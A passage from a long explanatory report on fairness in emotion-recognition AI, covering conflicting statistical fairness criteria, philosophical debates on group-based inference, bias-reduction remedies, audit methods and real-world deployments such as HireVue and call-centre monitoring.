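In one experiment, Fang and colleagues tested whether a model was equally accurate for different users and whether an irrelevant profile changed its answers. These are different ideas of fairness, and a system can pass either test and fail the other. Computer scientists have defined several such criteria, mostly for decisions about bail and loans, and have proved that some of them can't all be met at once. Philosophers disagree about the more basic question of whether it is fair to judge a person's feelings from facts about a group at all.

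### Four criteria for one detector

In an invented example, a university runs software on its students' weekly video calls with their tutors. When a student seems distressed, the software alerts a counsellor, who phones the student. In a typical week, 20% of international students and 10% of home students are distressed, and the rest are calm. With 1,000 students in each group, the results are:

| | International | Home |
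|---|---|---|
| Distressed, alert | 160 | 80 |
| Distressed, no alert | 40 | 20 |
| Calm, alert | 160 | 80 |
| Calm, no alert | 640 | 820 |
| Selection rate (share of all students with an alert) | 32% | 16% |
| Hit rate (share of distressed students with an alert) | 80% | 80% |
| False alarm rate (share of calm students with an alert) | 20% | 8.9% |
| Predictive value (share of alerts that are right) | 50% | 50% |

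Four common criteria compare the groups in different ways. The notation P(alert | calm, home) means the probability of an alert for a calm home student.

- Equal selection rates: P(alert | international) = P(alert | home)
- Equal error rates: P(alert | distressed, international) = P(alert | distressed, home), and P(alert | calm, international) = P(alert | calm, home)
- Equal predictive value: P(distressed | alert, international) = P(distressed | alert, home)
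- Counterfactual test: alert(x, international) = alert(x, home), where x is everything the camera and microphone recorded

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) defines all of these except the counterfactual test, for software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend.

The detector has equal predictive value for both groups but unequal selection rates. The unequal rates are hardly grounds for complaint, because even a perfect detector would alert the counsellor to 20% of one group and 10% of the other. Equal selection rates make more sense in hiring or admissions, where a law or policy may require equal shares.

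The error rates are more troubling. Distressed international and home students are equally likely to get a call, but calm international students are more than twice as likely as calm home students to get one.

The table can't show whether the detector passes the counterfactual test. To find out, the university would have to run the same videos again with different profiles and measure the flip rate, which should be zero.

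### Why the criteria conflict

The gap in false alarms doesn't require a careless or prejudiced designer. It follows from the base rates. Let p be a group's base rate of distress, h the hit rate, f the false alarm rate and v the predictive value. In a group of N students, pN are distressed, so the software makes phN correct alerts. The other (1 − p)N are calm, so it makes (1 − p)fN false ones. The predictive value is the correct alerts divided by all alerts:

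v = ph / (ph + (1 − p)f)

Solving for f gives the identity that Chouldechova uses:

f = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × h

For international students, this is 0.2/0.8 × 0.5/0.5 × 0.8 = 20%. For home students, it is 0.1/0.9 × 0.5/0.5 × 0.8 = 8.9%. Once h and v are the same in both groups, f can differ only because p does, and if p differs, f must differ too. The university can choose which inequality to accept:

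| What it equalises | What stays unequal (international, home) |
|---|---|
| Hit rate at 80%, predictive value at 50% | False alarm rate: 20%, 8.9% |
| False alarm rate at 8.9%, predictive value at 50% | Hit rate: 36%, 80% |
| Hit rate at 80%, false alarm rate at 20% | Predictive value: 50%, 31% |

Equalising false alarms while keeping the predictive value at 50% would leave 129 distressed international students without a call, instead of 40. Equalising both error rates at 80% and 20% would add 100 pointless calls to home students and help nobody. Chouldechova nevertheless thinks giving up equal predictive value may be the best choice in some cases, and suggests using a different threshold for each group. The university could then improve the trade-off by adjusting both groups' hit rates. But two students with the same score might get different results because of their group, so the detector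 would fail the counterfactual test.

This conflict emerged in a dispute over COMPAS, software that rates American defendants' risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova showed that these findings were compatible. In the data from Broward County, Florida, the recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones, so a rating that was equally reliable for both groups was bound to have unequal error rates.

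Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for software that reports a probability instead of a yes or no. They ask for calibration within each group, so that, for example, half of the international students who score 50% are distressed, and so are half of the home students with that score. They also ask that distressed students have the same average score in both groups, and that calm students do too.

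A short calculation shows the problem. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate. If distressed students average a score of S and calm students a score of C, then p = pS + (1 − p)C, or:

p/(1 − p) = C/(1 − S)

Two groups with the same S and C must therefore have the same p. For example, if distressed students average 50% in both groups, calm international students must average 12.5% and calm home students 5.6%. The only exception is a perfect detector, which gives every distressed student 100% and every calm student 0%. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that nearly meeting all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. Their theorem covers any method of assigning scores, so replacing the software with human judges would not help.

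Passing the counterfactual test doesn't guarantee that the software meets any of the other criteria. Suppose the software receives no information about which group a student belongs to. If distress looks the same in both groups, the error rates will be equal but the predictive values won't be. If one group shows distress less openly, the software will miss a larger share of that group's distressed members, so the error rates will be unequal too.

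### Choosing between the criteria

One way to resolve the conflict between these criteria is to argue that some of them don't measure fairness. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) makes this case against equal false alarm rates. It points out that calling the conflict a trade-off assumes that both sides matter morally, an assumption philosophers had not examined.

The distress detector gives some support to this argument. Suppose 1,000 more international students enrol, all so obviously cheerful that the software never flags them. The group now has 160 false alarms among 1,800 calm students, a rate of 8.9%, the same as for home students. The gap disappears, even though the software treats the original students as before. A false alarm rate therefore depends partly on how many easy cases a group contains.

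Still, false alarms are a burden, and a gap in their rates shows which group bears more of it. Chouldechova shows that when a high-risk rating adds a fixed penalty, the average penalty for innocent people differs between two groups by that penalty times the gap in their false alarm rates. If each needless call takes half an hour, calm international students lose an average of 6 minutes a week and calm home students lose 2.7.

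Equal predictive value matters to the counsellor. *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) explains that it makes a score mean the same thing for each group. If alerts were right 50% of the time for international students and 31% for home students, the counsellor would have a reason to take alerts about home students less seriously, and some who were distressed might suffer as a result.

The right choice also depends on what an alert leads to. If the counsellor offers help that students can refuse, missing a distressed student is probably the worse error, so equal hit rates should come first. If the university suspends students who seem unstable, false alarms matter much more, so a detector that is acceptable for offering help could be unfair for deciding suspensions.

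Perfect prediction would end the mathematical conflict, but it would not answer every objection. Farina argues in *From knowing too little to knowing too much* that software that accurately recognises and predicts emotions can be used to manipulate people and restrict their agency.

### Why emotion is harder than lending or bail

A bank eventually finds out whether a borrower repaid, while a court finds out whether police arrested a defendant again, which is an imperfect record of whether they reoffended. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that American police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so arrest data probably count some reoffenders as law-abiding.

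Distress may leave no record, because a student can hide it or it may pass before anyone asks. IFOW's *When machines misread our feelings* (2025) objects that emotion software treats surface cues, such as a furrowed brow or a change in typing speed, as evidence of an inner state. A precise score doesn't solve this. profryankim's *The Machine Is Certain* gives the example of a system that rates the message "Fine. It is what it is" as 97% likely to be sad. The figure may mean only that sadness is the most probable of the available labels.

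People also dispute which emotion label is correct, whereas in lending both sides can agree on whether a loan was repaid. A detector could have equal error rates across groups when the university checks it against students' own reports, but unequal rates when it checks against tutors' impressions.

The most serious problem is that the base rates may come from biased labels. Suppose that 10% of students are distressed in both groups, but the observers who labelled the training videos misread 100 calm international students as distressed. The recorded base rates would then be 20% for international students and 10% for home students, as in the original example. Suppose also that, of the 320 alerts about international students, 80 concern students who are distressed, 80 concern students the observers misread, and 160 concern other calm students. An auditor who relied on the labels would find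 a predictive value of 50% in both groups. The true predictive value is 25% for international students and 50% for home students, and the true false alarm rate for international students is 27%.

The university could then cite Chouldechova's identity to argue that the gap in false alarms is mathematically unavoidable. But the true base rates are equal, so the three group criteria don't conflict. The apparent trade-off would come entirely from the observers' mistake. Anyone who defends unequal errors this way should first show that the difference in base rates is real, preferably with self-reports. Even self-reports could mislead if one group is less willing to admit distress.

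### Two test cases

A formula can show that two fairness criteria conflict, but not whether using facts about groups is wrong in itself. Two cases help distinguish the ethical positions.

The first involves a display rule. In the university example, suppose that 40% of distressed international students smile through the call so as not to worry their tutor, but only 10% of distressed home students do. Software that never flags a smiling student would pass the counterfactual test, because it applies the same rule to everyone. But it would miss at least 40% of the distressed international students and as few as 10% of the distressed home students. To avoid this disparity, it would have to interpret the same smile differently depending on the student's background.

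In the other case, the bad meeting from earlier, 52% of the men and 48% of the women are angry, but the designer sets the priors at 70% and 30%. Here too, the software interprets the same signal differently because of a person's group.

### Treating people as individuals

The US Supreme Court has often said that the government must treat citizens as individuals, not simply as members of a racial, religious or sexual class. Eidelson (2020), in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, accepts this principle but rejects the common conclusion that the government must therefore ignore race.

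Eidelson argues that autonomy makes someone an individual in a morally important sense. Physical separateness isn't enough, because rocks are separate too. Autonomy is the capacity to make one's own choices and, over time, to shape one's own life and character. Respecting a person as an individual therefore means giving reasonable weight to the available evidence of those choices, which Eidelson calls the character condition. An employer who rejects an applicant because of an old conviction, despite clear evidence of reform, violates this condition even without considering race or gender.

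The condition requires a judge to consider evidence about the individual, but it also allows statistics about the group. Ignoring the group can even be disrespectful. Eidelson gives the example of an admissions committee that treats contact with professors as a sign of intellectual engagement. Professors are more likely to respond to white men who approach them, so a record of contact understates everyone else's engagement unless the committee corrects for this difference.

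In a close parallel, a student's background affects how strongly a smile suggests that she is fine, so Eidelson's account would allow the software to consider her background, and might require it. The exaggerated prior for anger fails the character condition because it can outweigh a woman's own raised voice. An accurate prior of 52% and 48% would satisfy the condition if it were combined with everything else known about the person. The best objection to that prior is that it doesn't improve the guesses.

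This account fits emotions imperfectly because people seldom choose them. Eidelson's condition protects what Maria says and does about her anger more clearly than it protects the anger itself. A further requirement, the agency condition, is that predictions about what people will do must leave room for them to decide otherwise. Software that treats an angry man as certain to shout would violate it, even if most angry men did shout.

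### Can a belief wrong someone?

Basu, in *What We Epistemically Owe To Each Other*, goes further and argues that a belief can wrong a person even when the evidence supports it and nobody acts on it. At a conference dinner, a guest mistakes a fellow philosopher for a waiter because of his skin colour and asks him for more water. Most of the staff are not white and most of the philosophers are, so the guess is reasonable. Basu thinks the guest still owes him an apology for the belief as well as the request.

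The explanation draws on the philosopher Peter Strawson, who distinguished being involved with people from observing them as objects. Basu's example of the observer is Sherlock Holmes, who infers strangers' habits from details such as calluses and custard stains. People resent his conclusions even though they are usually right. An emotion detector observes people in much the same way. Basu also argues that we owe more care to members of marginalised groups, who depend more on others' recognition for their self-respect. On this view, it is a more serious wrong when software incorrectly labels Black men as angry than when it makes the same mistake about white men.

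Basu's position counts against the anger prior even if the prior is accurate. In *The Specter of Normative Conflict*, Basu points out that in a world shaped by racism, evidence can support conclusions that people morally shouldn't draw. Something similar may be true of gender. If women hide their anger to avoid penalties, a low prior based on their behaviour adds to the harm.

The smile is harder for this view, as Basu partly recognises. Basu quotes a poem by Pat Parker that tells a white friend to forget that the speaker is Black, and never to forget it. Understanding someone can require knowing how their group has shaped their experience. Basu also grants that predicting a person's behaviour well is sometimes a way of caring about them. For example, a friend who knows that Maria goes quiet when she is angry isn't treating her as an object.

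In *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*, Enoch and Spectre deny that a belief can wrong anyone by itself. They accept that people feel hurt by beliefs, but say the wrong lies in something related, such as a racist attitude, a refusal to hear an explanation or a failure to look for more evidence. One of their arguments concerns probabilities. Suppose a recovering alcoholic comes home smelling of wine that somebody else spilled, and his partner's confidence that he is drinking again rises from 10% to 80%. The partner hasn't concluded that he is drinking, but he will probably be nearly as hurt as if the partner had. Some defenders of Basu's view say that high moral stakes raise the amount of evidence needed for a belief, but this doesn't explain what is wrong with a probability that correctly reflects the evidence.

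This objection is especially relevant to emotion software, which usually produces scores. A company couldn't answer Basu's complaint by reporting "80% angry" instead of "angry". Enoch and Spectre's alternative also fits software better. A program may have no beliefs in the ordinary sense, but the people who build and use it have duties to check its results and listen to the people it describes.

### When ignoring the group is unfair

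The counterfactual test has become the usual way to measure bias in language models. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 sets of fairness tests and found that a model that ignored group differences could score perfectly on 32 of them. They argue that this approach confuses two meanings of "discriminate", to tell apart and to treat unjustly. The US military draft, for example, applies to men and not to women, so a model that gives the same answer for both is wrong.

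Wang and colleagues wrote 16,000 questions to test for this, half of which call for a distinction between groups. In the United States, for instance, a synagogue is allowed to limit its search for an executive director to Jews, but most employers aren't allowed to consider religion. The researchers measured how often a model made the right distinction where one was needed (difference awareness) and whether it avoided making distinctions elsewhere (contextual awareness). Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o, which scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on older fairness tests, rarely scored above 0.75 on either measure. Guessing would score 0.33. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness.

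These ten models date from 2024, and none of the questions asked what someone feels, but the argument still applies to the smile. Software that treats every smile as reassurance applies one group's display rule to everyone, which looks neutral only to members of that group. *Don't go reading my emotions* (2025) calls this kind of harm emotional imperialism, in which a dominant group imposes its emotional norms on a marginalised one and marks the other group's norms as deviant and inferior. A smiling international student could have her reaction recorded as "inappropriate" when she was being polite.

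The main danger of distinguishing between groups, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, is doing so in the wrong situation, which is unfair discrimination and can present group differences as fixed. When they prompted models to make more distinctions, the models also made more where none were due. In the university example, most distressed international students don't smile. If the software stopped treating their smiles as reassurance, calm, smiling international students could get more needless calls than calm, smiling home students.

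This position doesn't justify the anger prior. A display rule changes what a signal means, whereas a gender prior favours one answer before there is any signal. It seems reasonable to allow a display rule when there is good evidence for it, and to be much more suspicious of a gender prior. The two can be hard to tell apart, because a designer who thinks women exaggerate their anger could present that stereotype as a display rule. Wang and colleagues' distinction between descriptive and normative questions helps here. Whether distressed students from some country smile more often is a descriptive question, which the university can check by asking the students how they felt.

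### Whose word counts

One way to mishandle a disagreement between a person and the software is what the philosopher Miranda Fricker (2007) termed "testimonial injustice", in which a speaker gets less credibility than she deserves because of the hearer's prejudice. People usually know more about their own feelings than anyone else does, so being overruled about them may be especially galling.

A biased prior can produce this result even if the software gives everyone's words the same weight. Suppose a calm person is four times as likely as an angry one to say "I'm not angry". In the meeting, someone raises their voice, which doubles the odds of anger, and then says they aren't angry. These are the probabilities of anger:

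| Prior | After the raised voice | After the denial |
|---|---|---|
| Men, true: 52% | 68% | 35% |
| Women, true: 48% | 65% | 32% |
| Men, exaggerated: 70% | 82% | 54% |
| Women, exaggerated: 30% | 46% | 18% |

With the true priors, the denial is enough to change the label to "not angry" for both men and women. With the exaggerated priors, the software still labels the man angry but would label a woman "not angry" for the same words in the same voice, solely because of a false assumption about men.

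Not every such disagreement is an injustice. Maria told her nephew that she liked the scarf, and a system that doubted her would have been right. McWilliams notes in *Testimonial Injustice and the Nature of Epistemic Injustice* that Fricker treats testimonial injustice as culpable, both ethically and as a failure of reasoning. An honest mistake based on good evidence doesn't qualify. Software can't be culpable, but a designer who sets a prior of 70% without checking it can be, and so can a manager who trusts the label over the employee.

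A display rule raises the same issue in a less obvious way. If the university learns that some international students hide their distress, the counsellor may start to doubt all of them when they say they are fine. This doubt would be unfair. The evidence justifies interpreting their smiles differently, but not distrusting what they say, because a student who smiles for her tutor may still answer a direct question truthfully.

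In an interview, Fricker and Law discuss silencing, the most severe form of this injustice, in which the hearer takes so little notice of a speaker that she might as well have said nothing. A detector that analyses only faces does something similar to everyone, since a student's "I'm fine" has no effect on her score. It doesn't single out any group, so it lacks the prejudice in Fricker's definition. But being unable to correct it is worst for the students whose faces it misreads most often.

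## Which remedies reduce the disparities, and what do they cost?

Most tested remedies reduce some gap between groups, but they usually lower accuracy, require sensitive data about each person, or widen a different gap.

### Deleting the demographic fields

The easiest remedy is to delete age, gender and nationality from the profile. This can work when the stored text itself is the problem. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet identified other people's emotions most accurately when it had no user profile.

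Deletion is much less effective when the remaining data reveal the same facts. Engineers call such data proxies, and a voice is a strong one. In *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*, Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) trained simple classifiers on synthetic voices and tested them on recordings of real video calls. The classifiers identified speakers' self-reported gender 96.2% of the time. They also placed 83% of speakers within one age band of the right one, but the synthetic voices came in only three age bands. If the test used the same three, always guessing the middle one would have scored 100%.

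Phone logs and writing are weaker proxies because each habit reveals little, but many habits together reveal more. Suppose men and women differ by 0.3 standard deviations (d) in how often they text. By the formula Φ(d/2), a guess at a person's gender from that habit alone would be right 56% of the time. For independent habits, the combined difference grows with the square root of their number, so fifty such habits would give a difference of 0.3 × √50 = 2.1, and the guess would be right 86% of the time. Real habits overlap, so fifty would reveal less, but the mood study in eight countries computed 105 features for each report.

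Software can learn different rules for men and women without a gender field. Deleting the field everywhere also prevents anyone from comparing the software's errors across groups. A reasonable compromise is to keep demographic data separate from the profile and use it only for training and testing.

### Rebalancing and debiasing during training

Developers can also change what a recogniser learns. *EMO-Debias* (Lin, Chou and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 ways of doing this for speech, using deliberately skewed training data. For four of the eight emotions in a set of podcasts, men supplied about 20 times as many training clips as women, and for the other four the ratio was reversed. For example, the model learned anger from 3,357 male clips and 167 female ones.

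These are the results for five of the methods with one of the two speech models. F1 is the average over all emotions, and the recall gap combines the differences in recall between men and women for each emotion. Both run from 0 to 100.

| Remedy | Gender labels needed | F1, podcasts | Recall gap, podcasts | F1, acted speech | Recall gap, acted speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 43 | 19 | 65 | 28 |
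| Discard clips until the genders are equal | Yes | 35 | 9 | 60 | 9 |
| Give more weight to the rarer gender | Yes | 37 | 8 | 65 | 17 |
| Concentrate on the group with the worst results | Yes | 42 | 16 | 62 | 19 |
| Represent clips of the same emotion more alike | No | 43 | 18 | 64 | 21 |
| Remove gender information | Yes | 39 | 52 | 64 | 64 |

Lin and colleagues favour reweighting (the third row) for developers who want to preserve their models' accuracy. On acted speech, it cut the gap by 11 points without lowering F1. On the podcasts, it more than halved the gap, but F1 fell by six points. Accuracy on the podcasts, measured as the share of all yes-or-no emotion labels that the model got right, rose from 72% to 75%. The two measures can move in opposite directions because F1 gives rare emotions as much weight as common ones.

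The methods that did not use gender labels hardly narrowed the gap on the podcasts. A company that deleted gender from its training data would therefore be unable to use the most effective methods for reducing gender bias.

The last row, adversarial training, has the most surprising result. This method adds a second network that predicts the speaker's gender from the recogniser's internal representation, and trains the recogniser to make those predictions fail. On the podcasts, the model then gave each emotion label to men and women at much more similar rates, but the recall gap nearly tripled. The recognisers could give a clip several labels, and Lin and colleagues suspect that removing gender disrupted what the model had learned about which emotions occur together.

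These experiments were stress tests in which the researchers created a gender imbalance in the training data. With equal numbers of men and women, the recall gap was only 8 points for the podcasts and 10 for acted speech, so the best remedies mostly undid that imbalance. A developer whose data are only mildly skewed has less to gain from these remedies.

Some newer methods seem to reduce disparities with less loss of accuracy. According to *CO-VADA* (2025), adding altered voices to the training data gave the best balance between accuracy and fairness in a comparison of methods on acted speech. Shamsaie and Modarressi added a small network to an existing speech model and trained it to separate what someone says, whose voice it is and how they sound, using batches with equal numbers of each kind of voice. The gender gap in recall on acted emotional speech fell from 4.4 to 1.8 points. For faces,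 *Balancing the Scales* (Rizvi, Seth and Narang, 2024) reports that a method based on the model's internal representations improved both fairness and accuracy. All three teams were testing their own methods.

A remedy that works in one language may work less well in another. In *Is It Still Fair?*, Upadhyay, Chien and Lee (2025) adapted an emotion recogniser from American English podcasts to Taiwanese Mandarin ones. Before any remedy, the model's rate of "angry" answers differed between men and women by 0.38 in English and 0.53 in Mandarin, where 0 would be equal. Reweighting reduced the difference to 0.16 in English but only to 0.32 in Mandarin (0.11 and 0.36 in a second set of results for the same method). Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that the fix did not carry over, although by their figures it helped somewhat.

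They then trained on both languages together, with an adversary and a rule that drew the representations of same-gender speakers closer across languages. In Mandarin, the difference for anger fell to 0.26. Overall recall was 1.2 to 2.5 points lower than without any fairness remedy, depending on the emotion. This estimate of the loss is rough, because the overall scores for anger are higher than the separate scores for men and women, which is hard to explain. The method also needs gender labels for speakers of both languages during training, but not afterwards.

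The adversary may have helped here because each model had to detect only one emotion. It probably did not remove all information about gender. A classifier that guessed between two genders from the model's representation of angry speech was right about 36% of the time. Reversing its answers would make it right about 64% of the time, which is better than chance.

### Teaching a language model to disregard a profile

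Fang and colleagues found that irrelevant user profiles changed how language models read emotions. They tried to remove this effect with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers so that it becomes more likely to produce the better one.

Fang and colleagues took 5,000 ordinary questions and gave each a randomly chosen user profile. They generated five answers to every question, three of them with an instruction to check whether the profile mattered and to say that it didn't. Another AI model judged the answers. A preferred answer had to be correct, show no influence from the profile and state that the profile was irrelevant. The rejected answers were wrong, some because of the profile and some for other reasons. A further filter kept about a fifth of the pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and the researchers trained two small models on 500 of those pairs.

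| | Gemma-2-2B, before | Gemma-2-2B, after | Qwen-3-1.7B, before | Qwen-3-1.7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in favour of advantaged users (points) | 5.5 | −2.3 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Emotion test, with profiles | 53.3% | 63.7% | 59.1% | 60.3% |
| General knowledge | 55.7% | 62.4% | 59.6% | 66.4% |
| Following instructions | 59.5% | 55.4% | 60.9% | 58.8% |

After training, both gaps shrank, but Gemma's also reversed, so it became slightly more accurate for disadvantaged users. Qwen's original gap was equivalent to less than one question on the emotion test, so its improvement could easily be due to chance. Both models became worse at following instructions, by 4.1 and 2.1 points.

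The rise in general knowledge is surprising for a method meant to reduce bias. Fang and colleagues suggest that learning to ignore irrelevant context improves reasoning in general. A simpler explanation is that every preferred answer was correct and every rejected one was wrong, so the training rewarded accuracy as well as ignoring the profile. Training another copy of each model on the same questions without profiles would show how much each contributed.

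The method may also make models ignore relevant profiles, an effect the experiment did not measure. Because the researchers attached profiles at random, they trained the models to ignore profiles but not to use relevant ones. For example, if Maria writes that her nephew forgot her birthday, a model trained this way might disregard the note in her profile that he is her only living relative. A better training set would also include questions that require the profile to answer correctly.

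### Adapting to the individual

A system can avoid many group stereotypes by learning how one person expresses emotion. *A Survey on Personalized Affective Computing in Human-Machine Interaction* (Li, Waleed and Salam, 2023) distinguishes this from personalisation by group, such as separate models for men and women. It cites several studies in which gender-specific models recognised emotions more accurately than general ones. But a woman whose voice is unlike most women's may get worse results from a women's model than from a general one.

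Researchers have tried for years to adapt emotion recognition to individuals. *Attentive to Individual* (Jeng-Lin Li and Chi-Chun Lee, 2019) described an emotion recognition network with a "personalized attention profile", which used counts of the kinds of words each person chose. The profile was a learned representation of one person instead of a demographic label.

*StudEmo* (Ngo, Candri and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to readers. The researchers asked 25 international students to rate their own emotional reactions to customer reviews, then trained models to predict each student's ratings. A model that used only the text reached an F1 of 25.1%. One that also received four reviews the student had already rated, along with the ratings, reached 34.3%. On a larger set of Reddit comments, the best personalised model raised F1 from 50.9% to 66.1%.

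The improvement was large for joy and trust, but none of the fully retrained models beat the text-only score for surprise. More importantly, the models had already learned from every student in the test, so the experiment shows what a system could do for an established user but didn't test new users.

Ihori, Yamane and colleagues (2025), in *Few-shot Personalization via In-Context Learning for Speech Emotion Recognition*, recorded 800 Japanese speakers acting seven emotions and kept 79 of them out of training and tuning to serve as new users. For each of the 79, they gave a speech-language model a few labelled recordings of that person before asking it to identify the emotion in a new one.

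| Labelled recordings | Average accuracy | Worst speaker | Best speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.4% | 37.4% | 90.0% |
| 1 | 69.8% | 41.1% | 91.1% |
| 3 | 73.2% | 44.6% | 94.9% |
| 7 (one per emotion) | 75.7% | 47.1% | 95.7% |

With personalisation, the worst-served speaker gained almost ten points, but the model was still wrong about that person more than half the time. The gap between speakers narrowed only from 53 points to 49.

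Accuracy was 69.0% with one neutral recording and 69.9% with four. Neutral recordings therefore helped, but less than recordings of the person sounding angry or afraid. For new users with no recordings, the model was about one percentage point less accurate than a version never trained to use them.

Ihori and colleagues told speakers to make their emotions as clear as possible, so the gains may not carry over to ordinary conversation. Collecting the recordings would also be awkward for Maria, who would have to act out fear and disgust for an app, or let it record her until she had felt them and then label the clips.

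Individual adaptation reduces Maria's privacy. It replaces a few facts that are also true of millions of other people with intimate recordings of her alone, and those recordings would reveal her gender anyway. A company could reduce the risk by keeping them on her phone, but somebody who gained access to the phone would still learn how she sounds when she is afraid.

Methods also differ in how easily a person could correct them. Ihori and colleagues' model uses labelled examples each time it makes a prediction, so a user could delete or relabel one and change the next result without retraining the model. One of Ngo and colleagues' models represents each reader as 50 learned numbers, and nobody could tell which one was wrong by looking at them.

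### Asking, correcting and declining to guess

Asking people how they feel is the most direct alternative to inferring it. PULSE's predictions for cancer survivors improved when they drew on the person's latest diary entry, and in Adler and colleagues' study a single depression questionnaire predicted later scores better than phone data did.

Asking users how they feel takes up their time, and they tire of it within weeks. A system could ask only when the answer would change what it does. For example, a car that would drive gently anyway doesn't need to ask Maria whether she is nervous.

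Letting users see and correct a profile helps only if the correction lasts. Suppose Maria finds that the car Affectiva imagines has classified her as fearful, and she deletes the entry. The camera will record the same grimaces tomorrow, and the system may classify her as fearful again. To prevent this, the system would have to store her correction and give it more weight than the grimaces. Users also have to notice a mistake before they can correct it, so people who check their settings would get more accurate profiles than those who don't.

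Showing the probability of each emotion can remove differences that arise when an app displays only the most likely one. Such an app may label a man angry and a woman sad even when its estimates for them are nearly identical. Showing the probabilities would not, however, correct a stereotype already present in the estimates.

Letting the software decline to infer has the same limit. In the meeting where a raised voice doubles the odds of anger, suppose the software answers only when the estimated probability of an emotion is at least 75%. With the true priors of 52% for men and 48% for women, it gives no answer after one cue and labels a man or a woman angry after two independent ones. With the exaggerated priors of 70% and 30%, the threshold still prevents some guesses about both, but the software labels a man angry after one cue and a woman only after three.

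Withholding a judgement when software is uncertain can also be unfair. Predictions are likely to be least certain for people who are rare in the software's data, so a distress detector that skips uncertain cases might lead to fewer calls being offered to students from small groups. A university could have a tutor ask those students how they are, which takes staff time but doesn't leave them out.

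### How to audit a deployed system

An auditor who cannot see inside a system can still test it by changing one thing at a time. For a chatbot with user memory, the auditor sends the same message with different profiles and measures how often the answer changes (the flip rate). The test needs two controls. The first repeats each message with the same profile, because many chatbots vary their answers anyway. If 8% of answers change between identical runs and 14% change when the profile does, most of the changes are noise. The second uses a profile with no demographic facts, which separates the effect of those facts from the effect of having a profile at all.

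The test should use messages whose correct interpretation doesn't depend on the user. Fang and colleagues chose their questions this way, and they recommend running such a test before adding user memory to a product.

Shamsaie and Modarressi did the equivalent for two commercial voice assistants, OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live. They generated 120 sentences in 24 synthetic voices, which combined two genders, three age bands and four accents. They measured how much each assistant's response changed when only the voice changed, and subtracted the change between two renderings of the same voice. For OpenAI's model, changing the voice altered the responses 23% as much as changing the sentence did, and for Google's, 19% as much.

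Both assistants also recognised the speaking style, such as cheerful or angry, more often in female voices, by 6.2 points for OpenAI's model and 5.1 for Google's. Because a single program generated all the voices, its female voices may simply have been more expressive. Shamsaie and Modarressi acknowledge this general problem and recommend using several voice generators along with real recordings.

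The auditor also needs self-report labels to find out which answers are right. The system's operator could ask a random sample of users what they felt, soon after the system made its inference. The sample has to include people the system did not flag, so that the auditor can find distressed students the system missed. Participation should be voluntary, and the auditor should compare response rates across groups, since people who decline to answer may feel different from those who agree.

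*Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) sets out a workflow for speech systems that starts by counting the men and women in the data for each emotion. The auditor then reports overall accuracy alongside the gender gaps in hit rates and false alarms, and checks how any remedy affects all of them. Hosseini and colleagues similarly want developers of face systems to publish bias scores alongside accuracy. Given Upadhyay and colleagues' results, it would be sensible to repeat the whole audit in every language the product supports.

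Checking one attribute at a time can miss disparities between groups defined by several attributes. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time for young women and older men, and 60% of the time for older women and young men. If the four groups are the same size, its accuracy is 70% for men, for women, for the young and for the old, so comparing by gender or age alone shows no disparity. Ogunnubi, Li and Schuller (2026) argue in *Explainable Speech Emotion Recognition* that standard fairness measures often miss such joint effects. They instead modelled errors from several attributes together, and found signs of gender bias in two widely used speech models.

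Testing intersecting groups takes a lot of data. Two genders, three age bands and four accents make 24 groups. With 50 self-reports per group, or 1,200 in all, an accuracy of 70% in any one group would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 900 reports per group, or more than 21,000 in all. An auditor with fewer reports should publish the margins, so that readers don't assume a system is unbiased just because the test was too small to detect bias.

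A group average can also hide differences between individuals. Triantafyllopoulos and Schuller (2024) object in *Enrolment-based personalisation for improving individual-level fairness in speech emotion recognition* that standard tests don't show how well a model works for different speakers. *Charting 15 years of progress in deep learning for speech emotion recognition* (2025) therefore scores each speaker separately and measures the inequality between them with a Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. The coefficient is 0 when the system works equally well for everyone and rises as the scores spread out.

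The Gini coefficient needs to appear beside the accuracy scores because it doesn't show how high they are. Two speakers with accuracies of 90% and 50% have a coefficient of 0.14, and so do two with 45% and 25%. Also publishing the accuracy for the worst-served tenth of speakers would reveal the difference.

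## Where are these inferences used, whom can they harm, and what does the law allow?

An audit can measure how often a system misreads people, but not how much each mistake harms them. Maria hears the wrong song if a music player wrongly infers that she is sad, but she may lose a job if an employer's software wrongly infers that she is hostile.

### Who uses emotion inference?

HireVue, an American company that runs recorded job interviews, used to score applicants' facial movements as well as their answers. EPIC complained about HireVue to the US Federal Trade Commission in 2019. In January 2021 HireVue announced that it had dropped the facial analysis, saying it added little to what the company learned from language, but it continued to score what applicants said.

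Call centres have also used the technology, sometimes to monitor their own staff. The New York Times reported in 2019 that the insurer MetLife was using software from Cogito that monitored calls and prompted agents on screen. A coffee cup icon meant the agent sounded tired, and a heart meant the agent should show more empathy. Budapest Bank in Hungary analysed the emotions of both customers and staff until the country's data protection authority intervened in 2022.

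Advertisers have long paid volunteers to watch commercials while a webcam records their faces. These volunteers know about the camera, but travellers at several British railway stations probably did not know about a pilot that WIRED described in June 2024. Cameras sent images to Amazon's software, which could estimate people's age, sex and emotions. According to project documents, the results could be used to measure satisfaction and raise advertising revenue.

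Drowsiness warnings are in use in cars, but emotion inference is mostly at an earlier stage. At a trade show in 2019, Kia demonstrated a cabin that adapts to passengers' moods. Affectiva's fearful-passenger profile is known only from the company's patent.

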